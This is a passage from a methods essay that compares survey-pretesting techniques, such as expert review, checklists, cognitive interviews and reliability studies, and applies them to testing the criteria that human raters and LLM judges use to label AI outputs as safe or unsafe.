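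Luna did much better when asked instead whether changing the named facts would get the request allowed, rating a valid explanation above an invalid one about 96% of the time. By analogy, a safety team should test what a justification predicts instead of asking whether it sounds right. If the judge's stated reason for marking a refusal unsafe is that the user wanted to poison a dog, the team can keep the wording of the refusal and replace the request with a harmless one. If the label stays "unsafe," the stated reason does not explain the label.

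### Using a paraphrase to predict verdicts

The judge's paraphrase of a criterion can be useful even if it doesn't accurately describe how the judge works. The team can treat it as a guess about the judge's labels and test it on new cases, so the first premise isn't needed. The second is easy to satisfy because the judge writes the paraphrase in a separate call, which leaves the evaluation prompt unchanged. The third still matters because someone has to work out what the paraphrase implies.

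The following check for the dog example combines this idea with the two-by-two cases. It is an extrapolation, and the evidence from *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* supports it only indirectly.

1. Give the judge the complete instrument without an item. Ask it to explain in its own words what would make an item unsafe, and to describe one item that it would mark unsafe and one that it would mark safe. Do not mention the user's request, because that would suggest an answer. Repeat the question in perhaps 20 separate calls and group the paraphrases by meaning.
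2. Write 40 new cases on different topics, ten for each combination of harmless or harmful request and harmless or harmful response.
3. Have people who have seen neither the criterion nor the judge's verdicts label the cases by each paraphrase. Record these labels as its predictions.
4. Run the judge on every case with the real prompt, in separate calls, and compare its verdicts with the predictions.

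The request for examples matters because a judge, like the rater in the constructed interview, may just repeat the criterion.

A wrong paraphrase can still agree with most of the judge's labels. Suppose the paraphrase is "mark unsafe if the assistant's reply would help someone do harm," but the judge marks nine of the ten plain refusals unsafe. If the paraphrase correctly predicts the labels on the other 30 cases, it is right on 31 of 40, or 78%. But it is right on only one of the ten refusals, which are the cases that show whether the judge takes the request into account.

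The table shows how to interpret the results for plain refusals, given that the author wants them marked safe.

| The paraphrase predicts | The judge chooses | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | The judge follows the intended reading on these cases |
| Safe | Unsafe | The paraphrase is no guide to the labels, which need repair anyway |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | The judge misreads the criterion, and the paraphrase suggests how |
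| Unsafe | Safe | The paraphrase raised a false alarm, at least for this judge |

An occasional error is not enough to conclude that a judge misread the criterion. If a judge follows the intended reading but has an independent 5% chance of error on each case, it will mark three or more of ten refusals unsafe about 1% of the time.

Another test is to replace the criterion with the paraphrase and see whether the judge's labels stay the same, but unchanged labels could mean that the judge ignored both texts. The judges in the experiment by Alloula and colleagues mostly kept their labels when the definition changed, so this test would be misleading for judges like them.

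The constructed cases alone would reveal a judge that counts the request. But a paraphrase can suggest a reading the designer had not considered. For example, a judge might paraphrase the criterion as "Mark unsafe if the response could upset the reader." The team could then add a gruesome but harmless answer about veterinary surgery and a calm, friendly one that recommends a lethal dose. A judge that follows this reading would mark the first unsafe and the second safe.

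### A framework without probes

*Old Experience Helps* (Li, 2025) adapts survey methods to text annotation by language models. It suggests that interview techniques such as open-ended questions and extensive probing "may have more limited utility for LLM annotation, at least in their direct form." It uses three checks on the labels instead.

Option randomization changes which answer goes with which letter, and position randomization changes the order of the options but keeps each option's letter. Reverse validation follows a question with its opposite. For instance, a question about a scientific paper's main contribution is followed by one about which contributions are not the main one.

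Li applied these checks to three sizes of Llama 3.1, which sorted 816 biomedical papers into three types of contribution. Between 5% and 25% of labels changed, fewer with the larger models. In rare categories, about half of the labels that agreed with the experts' labels were unreliable by these checks, so even a correct label can depend on how the options were arranged.

The experiment did not test Li's doubt about probing, because the models could output only a single token, such as the letter of an answer. The checks also do not reveal a stable misreading. A judge that counts the user's request could mark the refusal unsafe whatever the order of the options, and still correctly reverse its answer when asked whether the item is "not unsafe." A changed answer to a reversed question may also only mean that the judge handles negation badly. The checks find labels that depend on how the prompt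 is arranged. Researchers can use a paraphrase with constructed cases to look for a consistent rule that the author did not intend.

### Models as simulated interviewees and reviewers

Researchers also use language models in place of the people in a pretest. These simulated raters are useful only if they have the same trouble that human raters would. Questioning an LLM judge is a different task because the judge will apply the criterion itself, so its own reading is what matters.

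*More Parameters Than Populations* (Buskirk, Keusch and colleagues, 2025), a review of language models in survey research, describes an early example in which Adhikari and colleagues (2025) simulated cognitive interviews to pretest questionnaires across cultures, including US questions adapted for South Africa. The review concludes that the work shows both the promise and pitfalls of simulated personas, but gives no figures comparing them with human interviewees.

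Timo Lenzner and Patricia Hadler of GESIS, a German social science institute, compared ChatGPT 4o with human experts and respondents on four cognitive pretesting tasks, using ten items from earlier pretests. Their first results appear in *Evaluating applications of generative artificial intelligence in questionnaire design, evaluation and testing* (2025), a conference session of the European Survey Research Association. The model's output often overlapped with the experts' on the researcher's tasks, which were finding problems, suggesting probes and coding respondents' answers. When it took the respondent's role and simulated answers to probes, the results "only marginally" matched those of real respondents.

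*LLMs for survey pretesting* (2026) tested simulated interviews on 20 deliberately flawed questions and, as controls, seven questions from the European Social Survey. The best version found 75% of the known problems with few false positives. Simulated interviews and a simpler simulated expert review found different types of problem. Testing 20 questions took less than an hour and cost a few dollars.

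The 75% is the best of several results on a small set of questions, so the figure may be lower on another set. Prompts that worked well with open models worked poorly with the proprietary one. The open models found more flaws but were much worse at telling flawed questions from sound ones. The test also used flaws that researchers had planted. A model that can recognize from the text that a question asks two things at once may still miss a confusion nobody had anticipated.

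In *Survey question evaluation at scale*, Roberts, Sturgis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 check 118 draft questions against a standard list of 27 possible faults. GPT-4 flagged an average of 3.5 faults per question, the students who had written the questions flagged 6.3, and an expert flagged 12.1. These counts do not show which evaluations were right, because some flags may have been false alarms and the students may have been lenient with their own work. GPT-4 agreed with the expert on 63% of decisions, and the students did so on 64%.

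A newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did better than GPT-4 in some areas. On 30 of the questions, Sonnet flagged 31% of the possible problems with sensitive content or wording, compared with 10% for GPT-4 and an average of 39% for three experts. Sonnet fell further behind the experts on questions that relied on respondents' knowledge or memory, where it flagged 18%, GPT-4 9% and the experts 29%. Roberts and colleagues suggest that such demands may be harder for a model to judge from the text alone.

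### Why a model may miss what confuses people

Researchers use pretests to find differences in how people understand the same words, but simulated respondents tend to differ from one another less than people do. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, using 22 new questions in a survey of Baltimore City and Baltimore County. They used GPT-4.1 to create a simulated counterpart for each of 1,271 people from the previous year's survey, based on that person's background and earlier answers. They registered the predictions before anyone answered the new questions, so the model could not have memorized the results.

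The simulation ranked the questions fairly well by their average answers (a correlation of 0.71), but poorly by how much the answers varied (0.31, not statistically significant). On a common scale, the average variance was 0.06 for simulated respondents and 0.10 for real ones. Some averages were also far off. For example, the simulated residents said they walked a few times a week, while the real ones said a few times a month.

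Bafna and colleagues studied which questions were worth including and did not test whether a model could reveal misunderstandings. Their result may not extend to interpretation, but if simulated answers vary less than real people's, simulated readings of a question may too. A hundred personas run on the same model may share one reading of "harmful." In that case, a hundred simulated interviews provide little more information than one, and the formula for independent interviews does not apply.

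A researcher at NORC, a US survey organization, similarly argued that simulated answers lack the messiness of human ones and are therefore a poor baseline for testing new questions. In a rating task, some of that messiness comes from raters who skip or forget guidelines, or who tire during long sessions. A model that receives the full guidelines with every item does not have these problems. Telling it to act like a tired crowd worker may produce a stereotype of tiredness instead of the mistakes that tired people make.

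Models can also make pretests cheaper by interviewing people. Hinck, King and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Evidence that Respondents Understand Your Survey Questions?*, built a chatbot that asks respondents how they understood a question, then summarized the interpretations in the transcripts. For some of the most common survey questions, they found large gaps between what researchers meant and what respondents understood. A safety team could have a similar chatbot interview human raters after they label the plain refusal. The team would still have to check the transcripts for leading probes, as it would with a human interviewer.

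## Which methods find which kinds of problem

In an expert review, specialists in questionnaire design read a draft criterion before any rater sees it and note what could go wrong. They work alone or as a panel, and either comment freely or follow a checklist. Survey researchers have compared such reviews with cognitive interviews, behavior coding and conventional pretests since the early 1990s. The methods often find different faults in the same questions.

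### Reading a draft without respondents

The Questionnaire Appraisal System (QAS) is a checklist that the Research Triangle Institute, a US research organization, developed mainly to teach inexperienced question writers. *Questionnaire Pretesting Methods* (Rothgeb, Willis and Forsyth, 2005) reprints the form. For each question, a reviewer answers yes or no to 26 checks and describes the problem after every yes. The checks cover reading the question aloud, instructions, clarity, assumptions, knowledge and memory, sensitivity or bias, and answer options.

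Three of the checks are about how an interviewer reads the question, so they don't apply to a rating task. Most of the others could apply, although this is an extrapolation. One is whether it is clear what the question includes and excludes. For the criterion "mark unsafe if the response is harmful," this check might lead a reviewer to notice that "response" could mean the whole conversation. Another is whether people know the answer, and raters may not know that a drug is toxic to dogs. A third is whether any answer options are missing, such as "cannot tell." The checklist only prompts the reviewer, though, and someone who has always judged only the model's reply may never think that "response" could mean anything else.

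Computer programs can also check a draft, and *Evaluation Procedures for Survey Questions* (Saris, 2012) describes two. The Question Understanding Aid (QUAID) flags unfamiliar technical terms, vague relative terms, ambiguous noun phrases, complex syntax and sentences that overload working memory. It works only in English. With the Survey Quality Predictor (SQP), the user codes about 50 characteristics of a question, such as whether it has an introduction and how its answer scale is labeled. The program predicts the question's quality from experiments with about 4,000 other questions. Those were all survey questions, so there is no basis for applying SQP's predictions to a rating criterion.

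Neither program can detect whether a question measures what its author wants to know. Saris describes researchers who wanted opinions on income equality but asked whether the government should make sure that people get a job. That question is easy to understand, but it measures support for full employment. Similarly, "mark unsafe if the response mentions a weapon" is clear, but it is the wrong criterion for a developer who wants to measure harm. In the dog example, QUAID might flag "harmful" as vague but would be less likely to flag "response", the ordinary word that raters misread.

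### Which method finds the most

*Evaluating Survey Questions* (Yan, Kreuter and Tourangeau, 2012) summarizes the main comparisons. In 1994, Stanley Presser and Johnny Blair repeatedly tested one questionnaire with four methods: conventional pretests, behavior coding, cognitive interviews and expert panels. The expert panels found the most problems and cost the least per problem found, while the cognitive interviews found the fewest problems. In 1999, Willis, Schechter and Whitaker compared expert review with behavior coding and with cognitive interviews at two organizations. Expert review again found the most problems.

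In both studies, however, different people applied the different methods, so differences in the results may be due to the people. Rothgeb and her colleagues designed an experiment to separate the effect of the method from the effect of the people using it. The US Census Bureau, RTI and the research company Westat each supplied three researchers. Each researcher reviewed one questionnaire informally, applied the QAS to a second and conducted three cognitive interviews about a third. The assignments rotated so that every organization applied every method to all 83 questions.

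With the QAS, researchers flagged a question as problematic 98% of the time, compared with 52% for expert review and 49% for cognitive interviews. Expert review and interviews had similar rates but often flagged different questions, with a correlation of only 0.27 between the two methods.

The rate for the QAS is so high partly because a single yes was enough to flag a question. If each of the 26 checks had an independent 5% chance of a mistaken yes, a faultless question would be flagged 74% of the time. Rothgeb and colleagues suspect that the checklist produced many false alarms, and they point out that a stricter threshold, such as six failed checks, might have led to very different results. They also reject judging methods by the number of findings, since a method that flags everything would always rank first.

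A Dutch study had the opposite result to the early comparisons. In *The Productivity of the Three-Step Test-Interview (TSTI) Compared to an Expert Review*, Jansen and Hak (2005) examined six questions about drinking that people answer on their own. For the expert review, they searched the literature and interviewed one of the questionnaire's authors and two of its users. They then tested the questions in Three-Step Test-Interviews with 16 people, who mostly differed in life stage and education.

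The expert review identified 17 places in the questionnaire where people might have trouble. The interviews confirmed 14 of these and revealed 10 more. The other three predicted problems may have been false alarms, or they may have been too rare to show up. A problem that affects 5% of people has a 44% chance of not occurring in 16 interviews. The comparison favors the interviews somewhat, because the researchers had developed the interview method and already knew what the review had predicted.

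### What kinds of problem they find

Rothgeb and colleagues took the 15 questions that researchers had flagged most often and sorted their problems by kind. The table shows how many problems of each kind came from each method, calculated from the published percentages.

| Problem | Expert review | QAS | Cognitive interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear topic or term | 19 | 50 | 38 |
| Question structure, such as awkward syntax | 14 | 22 | 3 |
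| Unclear time period | 3 | 22 | 5 |
| Information hard to recall or unavailable | 5 | 33 | 14 |
| Mistaken assumption about the respondent | 6 | 20 | 7 |
| Missing answer options | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| Difficult for the interviewer | 6 | 22 | 0 |
| Other | 9 | 20 | 7 |
| Total | 65 | 198 | 75 |

Half of the problems the cognitive interviews revealed were unclear topics and terms. Expert reviewers noticed awkward sentences more often than interviewers did, perhaps because respondents can work out what a clumsy question means without mentioning the wording. No interviewer reported difficulty administering a question, and Presser and Blair also found that cognitive interviews did not reveal such difficulties. In their study, conventional pretests and behavior coding found most of the problems that affected interviewers.

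These counts need some caution because they cover only 15 questions and because the three lead researchers, who had taken part in the testing, classified the problems together. When they grouped the problems by the four stages of answering, the methods did not differ significantly. Most of the problems each method found were in comprehension.

The drinking questionnaire shows the kinds of problems that experts on a topic can miss. One question asked how often people had drunk six or more glasses in a day during the past six months. To reduce shame, its introduction said that a considerable part of the population drinks that much. This disturbed one woman, who thought such people were alcoholics. A shift worker at a brewery ticked both "3 or 4 times a week" and "don't know" because he drank heavily that often in his weeks off and hardly drank in other weeks.

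Experts had expected people to have trouble calculating an average, but they had not expected some people to have drinking habits that no single answer could describe correctly. Jansen and Hak trace many of the unexpected problems to unusual habits like these or to what drinking means in a particular part of the population. A reviewer cannot find these problems by examining a question's grammar or logic.

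The answer options in this question also caused trouble, although the review had raised no objection to them. One woman wanted to tick "2 or 3," which was not available, and a man chose "3 to 5 times these six months" when he meant three to five times a week. This conflicts with the results of Rothgeb and colleagues, whose interviews revealed only one of the 13 cases of missing answer options. The difference may arise because someone filling out a questionnaire alone has to find a box for their answer, whereas in an interview they can answer in their own words and let the interviewer find one.

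Van der Zouwen and Smit also compared predicted faults with observed ones. They tested questions from a survey of older people in six ways. Four needed no new interviews: a review by five experts, two checklists that the researchers applied themselves, and a program that predicts question quality. The other two were simple behavior counts and the coding of whole exchanges mentioned earlier. According to Presser and colleagues, three of the four predictive methods largely agreed with one another, but the predictions and the coding identified very different problems.

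Coded interviews can miss problems, because respondents can misread a question without showing it. Van der Zouwen and Smit therefore overstate what coding can detect when they conclude that reviews show which problems could occur and coded interviews show which did. If reviewers predict a problem that coders never observe, the prediction may be wrong or the coders may have missed the problem, and more coding of the same kind will not show which.

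### Methods and problem types

The next table combines these comparisons. "Unclear task" means that people understand the words but either don't know what they have to do or cannot do it. "Administration trouble" affects the interviewer, and "analysis trouble" affects the researcher, who may be unable to use the answers as planned. SQP is not in the table because it predicts overall quality.

| Problem | Expert review | QAS | QUAID | Cognitive interviews | Behavior coding |
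|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood terms | Often found, except local meanings | Often flagged, probably with false alarms | Flags vague or unfamiliar words | Often found | Found only if people show confusion |
| Unclear task | Awkward wording more than difficult recall | Often flagged | Flags complex sentences | Difficult recall more than awkward wording | Found, but not separable from misunderstood terms |
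| Missing answer options | Seldom found | Often flagged | No check | **Studies conflict** | Answers that fit no option are a clue |
| Administration trouble | Sometimes found | Often flagged | No check | Seldom found | Often found |
| Analysis trouble | Often found | No check | No check | Often found, in one study | Not found |

The table may make the evidence look stronger than it is. The row on analysis trouble depends on Presser and Blair's study of one questionnaire. The entries for QUAID list the problems the program is designed to detect, not how often it is right. The clue to missing options is an inference from what behavior coders record.

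The studies also conflict about expert review as a whole. Expert review found more problems than cognitive interviews in two of the comparisons, about as many in the experiment by Rothgeb and colleagues, and fewer in the Dutch study. The studies differed in the number of reviewers, the review procedure and the quality of the questionnaires, so these results do not support a general ranking of the methods.

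### Why the methods disagree

Yan and colleagues give three possible reasons for such disagreements. The methods may find different real problems, each method may be unreliable, or some of the problems may not be real.

The most welcome explanation for disagreement between methods is that they find different real problems, because a team could then combine the findings. Rothgeb and colleagues consider this plausible for their questions, which were so faulty that each method may have found different problems. Suppose a question has ten real faults and two methods each find three of them at random. On average, the methods will share only 0.9 findings, and there is a 29% chance that they will share none, even though every finding is correct. As a team repairs the worst faults, fewer remain to be found, and the methods should agree more.

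A method is unreliable if repeating it gives different results. Willis, Schechter and Whitaker measured this by comparing how often each question appeared to have a problem. The correlation was 0.79 between two trials of behavior coding and 0.68 between two organizations' cognitive interviews. In the experiment by Rothgeb and colleagues, pairs of organizations agreed much less, with correlations of 0.34 to 0.38 across all three methods.

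Part of this gap may arise because each organization in that experiment tested each question in only three cognitive interviews. If a problem occurs in 30% of interviews and the interviewer always notices it, an organization has a 66% chance of finding it, and there is a 45% chance that only one of two organizations does. The scores also ran only from 0 to 3, which tends to lower a correlation.

Unreliable methods cannot agree closely with each other, even when they detect the same thing. If their errors are independent, the correlation to expect between two methods is:

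*r* = *t* × √(*r*₁ × *r*₂)

Here *t* is the correlation the methods would have without error, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are their correlations with their own repetitions. If behavior coding and cognitive interviews measured exactly the same faults (*t* = 1), repetition correlations of 0.79 and 0.68 would give a correlation of only 0.73 between the methods. If expert review and cognitive interviews each correlated 0.3 with their own repetition, we would expect them to correlate at most 0.3 with each other. The 0.27 Rothgeb and colleagues observed is therefore weak evidence that the two methods find different things.

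Theresa DeMaio and Ashley Landreth tested the reliability of cognitive interviews by asking three organizations to examine the same questionnaire with their usual methods. Each organization had two interviewers, who each conducted five interviews. The interviews took place in homes or a laboratory and relied on thinking aloud or probes. The organizations differed in how many problems they reported, and most of the specific problems were each reported by only one organization. The organization that reported the fewest problems was the only one that did not review its recordings. DeMaio and Landreth suspect that notes and memory were not enough, but the organizations differed in too many other ways to be sure.

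The same study included three expert reviewers, whom *Examining expert reviews as a pretest method* (DeMaio and Landreth, 2004) discusses separately. All three had at least ten years of relevant experience and received the same instructions and 48 questions about recycling, but their results differed greatly.

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 158 | 27 | 65 |
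| Questions with at least one problem | 46 | 19 | 40 |
| Questions affected by the expert's five main problems | 38 | 14 | 10 |

The experts reported 204 different problems, and only 21% of them came from more than one expert. Given these figures, all three experts can have reported at most four of the same problems. When each expert named the five worst questions, only one question was on every list.

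The lists differed so much in length that agreement could not have been high. Even if Expert A had reported everything the other two did, at most 92 of the 158 problems, or 58%, would have been reported by at least two experts. Some experts may also have mentioned a recurring fault once, while others repeated it for every question. DeMaio and Landreth did not record how long each review took. But different reporting habits do not explain why the experts disagreed about the worst questions, since each expert had to name the same number of them.

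Presser and Blair had found expert panels relatively consistent from one trial to the next. This may not be a contradiction, because their experts worked in groups, and discussion can add problems that one member missed and remove those that only one member believes are real. DeMaio and Landreth recommend panels, or at least a structured checklist, for this reason, although their study tested neither.

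Agreement about which questions have problems is easier to reach than agreement about what the problems are. Experts A and C flagged 46 and 40 of the 48 questions, so they had to agree on at least 38 of them, whatever their reasons. Presser and colleagues report that DeMaio and Landreth's interviewing teams and the experts also agreed much more on which questions had problems than on what the problems were. With a safety instrument of five criteria, agreement about which criteria have problems would be almost meaningless. Reviewers and interviewers should therefore write down the unintended reading they have in mind, for example "counts the user's request", and compare those notes.

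The third explanation is false alarms, which none of these comparisons can measure. The experiments on probing described earlier suggest that interviewers can create problems, and an expert can imagine a confusion that nobody will have. Yan and colleagues point out that the studies seldom checked whether the reported problems made answers less accurate. Agreement between methods does not show that a problem is real either, because two experts who learned from the same textbook may raise the same unnecessary objection.

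Overlap can still help a team decide what to look at first. All three interviewing teams found problems with most of the questions in which at least two experts had agreed on a specific fault. But those questions may have had more faults than the others, which would make any method more likely to flag them.

### What carries over to safety criteria

None of the comparisons involved safety raters, so applying their results to rating instruments is an extrapolation. The extrapolation is safest for misunderstood terms, because raters read words as respondents do. The Dutch study is the closest match, since its participants worked alone on a written form. Local meanings may matter for raters too. For instance, a rater who hunts might not count a hunting rifle as a "weapon", and a panel of colleagues in one office could overlook this. A team should therefore interview raters with varied backgrounds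 even after a thorough expert review.

Missing answer options are likely to be a problem in rating tasks too, because raters, like survey respondents, have to choose from fixed labels. Reviewers can look for missing options without any raters, for example by trying to label a truncated response or one in a language they can't read. The Dutch results suggest following this with a few interviews in which raters use the real screen.

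Survey findings about unclear tasks apply only partly to rating tasks, because much of the recall trouble in surveys involves remembering one's own past, such as the amount of a telephone bill. The survey comparisons do not show which method would best reveal that a rater has forgotten a guideline or lacks specialist knowledge. A think-aloud seems promising because the rater might mention what they are unsure of.

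Administration trouble depends most on an interviewer being present. A rating task has no interviewer to misread a question aloud or skip an instruction, so the strong results for behavior coding and conventional pretests in that row do not apply directly. Some of the trouble may still occur in rating tasks, because an interviewer's mistake may begin with a respondent's confusion, which a rater could share. Dijkstra and Ongena (2006), in *Question-answer sequences in survey interviews*, analyzed 14,265 exchanges about 80 questions and found that the questionnaire's design affected respondents' behavior, and that interviewers' inadequate behavior was mostly a reaction to respondents rather than to the design itself.

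The remaining administration problems in a rating task come from software. A screen may cut off a long response, or a program may put the criterion and the output into the judge's prompt in the wrong order. Specialists in questionnaire wording will not find these faults by reading the criterion, so someone has to open the real screen or print the complete prompt.

Expert review is probably the best way to find analysis trouble, because raters do not know how the team will use their labels. Suppose a developer wants to report violent and sexual content separately but gives raters a single "unsafe" label. Even if every rater understands the task perfectly, the labels will not distinguish the two kinds of content. A reviewer can notice this by comparing the instrument with the planned report. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Evaluating Survey Questions* (2016), a US government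 inventory of methods, advises defining the concept and the use of the data before drafting questions. Researchers who discover during testing that the concept is unclear have to go back and define it.

Survey organizations usually begin with the cheaper methods. *Comparing Pretesting Methods* (2004), a U.S. Census Bureau paper, lists expert review, appraisal forms and cognitive interviews for early use, and behavior coding and debriefing for a field test or the survey itself. The bureau's *Questionnaire Testing and Evaluation Methods for Censuses and Surveys* recommends using several methods, although some of the methods it describes do not satisfy the bureau's pretesting requirement. A safety team could follow the same order. Two or three people would review the draft separately before discussing it, and the author would settle any ambiguity they find. The team would then interview raters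 and run a trial with constructed cases.

The order also makes sense for an LLM judge, and if reviewers find an ambiguity in the criterion, the team needs to resolve it for both people and models. But a prediction that a long sentence will confuse readers is based on human memory and attention, so the team would have to test it by running the judge with the original sentence and with a shorter version.

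## Whether pretest findings predict bad data

A pretest can find many problems and still miss the ones that distort people's answers. Respondents may struggle with a clumsy question but answer it correctly, or quickly give a wrong answer to one that is easy to read. To learn whether a pretest method's findings matter, researchers have to compare them with the quality of the data the same questions later produce.

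Yan and colleagues describe two early comparisons with encouraging results. Willis and Schechter (1997) ran several experiments and concluded that predictions from cognitive interviews largely came true in the field. Forsyth, Rothgeb and Willis (2004) used the questions from the three-organization experiment in a telephone survey, and those that had looked problematic in the pretests caused problems again. However, they measured problems by behavior coding, interviewers' ratings and missing answers, and a respondent can misunderstand a question and answer it confidently without affecting any of these measures.

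### Reliability, validity and latent class error

A question is reliable if people who answer it twice give the same answer. Researchers usually repeat the interview after a week or more and correlate the two sets of answers. The interval has to be long enough for people to forget what they said, but short enough for the true answer to stay the same.

A question is valid if its answers reflect what its author wants to measure. The best check is an outside record. Where none exists, researchers can correlate the answers with those to another question that ought to be related:

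correlation = *r* × *v* × *c*

Here *r* reflects the question's reliability, *v* reflects its validity, and *c* is the true correlation between the two traits. Because *c* does not depend on the wording, the wording with the highest observed correlation is the most accurate if all the wordings ask about the same trait.

Latent class analysis estimates error rates without records or a second interview. Researchers ask several questions about the same yes-or-no fact and assume that each respondent belongs to a hidden "yes" or "no" group. A statistical model estimates how often people in the "yes" group answer no (false negatives) and people in the "no" group answer yes (false positives). It normally assumes that, within each group, errors on one question are independent of errors on the others. Kreuter, Yan and Tourangeau checked such estimates against alumni records. The model correctly identified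 the worst question, but its error rates were often far off.

### Fifteen questions and five methods

Yan and colleagues compared expert review and cognitive interviews with these three measures. They used five sets of three questions each. The sets covered helpful neighbors, reading books, concern about diet, doctor visits and liking skim milk. In the sets about neighbors and books, they deliberately made one question worse.

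Four experts rated every question from 1 (very good) to 5 (very bad). Five interviewers conducted 45 cognitive interviews, testing each question on 15 people. The researchers counted a problem only if both the interviewer and an observer behind a one-way mirror noted it. They then asked 3,000 people the six questions about neighbors and books in a web survey, and 2,020 of them answered again about five weeks later. Another 2,410 people answered the other nine questions only once, so the study has no reliability figures for those nine.

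The diet questions show how sharply the methods could conflict.

| Question | Experts' rating (5 is worst) | Interviews with a problem | Latent class error | Size of correlation with support for a healthy diet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How concerned are you about your diet, from 0 to 9? | 4.00 | 60% | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Do you care about your diet strongly, somewhat, a little or not at all? | 4.50 | 0% | 0.47 | 0.40 |
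| Do you worry about what you eat or not? | 4.25 | 13% | 0.39 | 0.35 |

The interviews and the validity estimates ranked the three questions in the same order, and the latent class model reversed it. The experts thought all three were poor and hardly distinguished between them.

The damaged questions were also hard to detect. One question, about whether people in the area were willing to help their neighbors, was changed to say "other people" instead. Only the interviews singled it out. Six people had problems with it, compared with four and three for the other wordings. The damaged book question asked for the number of books read in whole or in part, "either hardcover or paperback, including graphic novels." No method ranked it worst. The experts gave it the best average rating in its set, and its reliability was slightly higher than that of the other wordings. A researcher's belief that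 a question is flawed is therefore not enough to show that it produces worse data.

The next table gives correlations across all 15 questions, with each question's validity estimate divided by the lowest in its set to make the sets comparable. With 15 questions, a correlation is statistically significant if its absolute value is about 0.51 or larger.

| Measures compared | Expected sign | Correlation |
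|---|---|---|
| Problems in interviews and validity | Negative | −0.72 |
| Experts' bad ratings and latent class error | Positive | 0.53 |
| Experts' bad ratings and validity | Negative | 0.23 |
| Experts' bad ratings and problems in interviews | Positive | −0.41 |
| Problems in interviews and latent class error | Positive | −0.57 |
| Latent class error and validity | Negative | 0.76 |

Interview findings correlated with validity in the expected direction, and so did expert judgments with the latent class estimates, but the other four correlations had the wrong sign. For example, questions with more error in the latent class model tended to have higher validity. Yan and colleagues conclude that latent class analysis cannot replace direct estimates of validity.

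Much of the strong agreement between interviews and validity comes from the three diet questions. Without them, the published figures give a correlation of about −0.37, which could easily arise by chance among 12 questions. The validity standard was also loose. It was correlation with education for the book questions and correlation with support for a healthy diet for the skim milk question, although many people who favor healthy diets dislike skim milk.

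Individual interviewers agreed little about which questions caused problems, with correlations of 0.14 to 0.33 among the three who conducted at least seven interviews each. Experts and interviewers agreed closely on which questions caused recall problems (0.86), but not on which caused comprehension problems (−0.09). This is discouraging for safety ratings, because misreading a criterion is a comprehension problem.

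### Accuracy against records

Checking answers against records is a firmer test of accuracy than checking them against a related question. In a 2015 presentation, *A Comparison Of Ex‐ante, Laboratory, and Field Methods for Evaluating Survey Questions*, Maitland took questions from published studies that had compared people's answers with records and tested how well pretest findings predicted each question's accuracy. The table includes the QAS checklist.

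| Pretest findings used | Variation in accuracy explained |
|---|---|
| Expert review | 36% |
| QAS | 10% |
| Cognitive interviews | 7% |
| Expert review and cognitive interviews | 41% |
| All three | 41% |

Expert review was clearly the best single predictor, which contradicts the pattern Yan and colleagues found. Interviews explained only 7% on their own, but adding them to expert review raised the share explained by five percentage points. The two methods therefore seem to have detected largely different causes of error. The checklist added nothing to the other two.

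These percentages are uncertain because the reported coefficients imply that the analysis covered only about 40 to 55 questions. A model also usually explains less variation in new questions than in those used to fit it. Record checks, moreover, cover facts that people may forget or prefer not to admit. An expert can recognize a sensitive question by reading it, but a respondent who hides the truth in a survey may also hide it in a cognitive interview. This could explain some of the experts' advantage. If so, the advantage would be smaller for rating tasks, because raters report on a text in front of them.

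### Trouble in the field

The same presentation used a 2006 survey with 88 questions to predict signs of trouble in recorded interviews. Maitland compared expert review, the QAS, cognitive interviews and the computer programs QUAID and SQP. The table orders the methods by how well models based on each one fit the data.

| Outcome in the survey | Order of the methods, best first |
|---|---|
| Missing answers | Interviews; QAS; expert review; SQP and QUAID |
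| Requests for clarification | Interviews, expert review and QAS; QUAID |
| Adequate answers | Interviews and QAS; expert review and SQP |
| Response time | QAS; interviews, expert review and QUAID; SQP |

Cognitive interviews did much better here than in the record checks. A likely reason is that interviewers look for visible difficulties, such as missing answers and requests for clarification, while many inaccurate answers come from people who show no difficulty. The two analyses used different questions, though, so the difference may have other causes.

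Maitland tested the idea that several methods together predict trouble better than any single method. This held for every outcome except response time, for which the recall problems flagged by the QAS were enough. Maitland also tested the idea that methods closer to real survey conditions predict better. The results supported this for missing answers, partly supported it for adequate answers, and did not support it for the other two outcomes.

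Maitland and Stanley Presser later published the field tests in *How do question evaluation methods compare in predicting problems* (2018). Like the slides, the paper reports partial support for both ideas. It adds that the methods performed somewhat differently for subjective and objective questions. The dissertation, which has the same title as the presentation, also favors combining methods because they differ in the types of problem they can detect. Neither work uses the 36% and 7% figures to rank expert review and interviews in general.

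### Stability in repeat interviews

The 2006 survey also repeated 53 questions two weeks later. According to Maitland, the best available predictors of whether answers stayed stable were recall problems found by the QAS and by interviews, sensitivity problems found by expert review, response category problems found by QUAID, and, for subjective questions, SQP's overall score. Maitland does not report how well these predicted stability.

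*Comparing Methods for Assessing Reliability* (2020), a later study, suggests that such predictions can be poor. It used repeat interviews from a US study of tobacco use and health. According to Tourangeau, Yan and colleagues, 407 adults and 117 young people completed the interview twice, 6 to 24 days apart. The 2020 paper compared several reliability statistics with two methods that examine questions without collecting answers, and with missing answers and response times.

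The statistics based on people's answers mostly agreed with one another. Kappa correlated highly with both the share of people who changed their answer and the correlation between the two interviews. Estimates from the main study's repeated waves and from latent class models also agreed well with the traditional measures. The methods based only on the question's text were at best weakly related to reliability, as were missing answers and response times. QUAID predicted missing answers and response times among adults, so it may find questions that are hard to answer but not those that people answer inconsistently.

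### Predicting quality from the form of a question

SQP makes a more ambitious prediction, because it gives a number for the quality of a question that nobody has answered yet. Felderer, Repke and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting the Validity and Reliability of Survey Questions*, describe the latest version, SQP 3.0. It learned from 6,218 questions about attitudes, in experiments that asked the same people about several topics with several answer formats. Such experiments separate three sources of variation in the answers: the opinion (*F*), people's reaction to the format (*M*) and random error (*E*). SQP defines reliability and validity as:

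reliability = (*F* + *M*) / (*F* + *M* + *E*)

validity = *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If opinion accounts for 60% of the variation, format for 20% and random error for 20%, reliability is 0.80 and validity is 0.75. Multiplying them gives an overall quality of 0.60, the share of variation that comes from the opinion.

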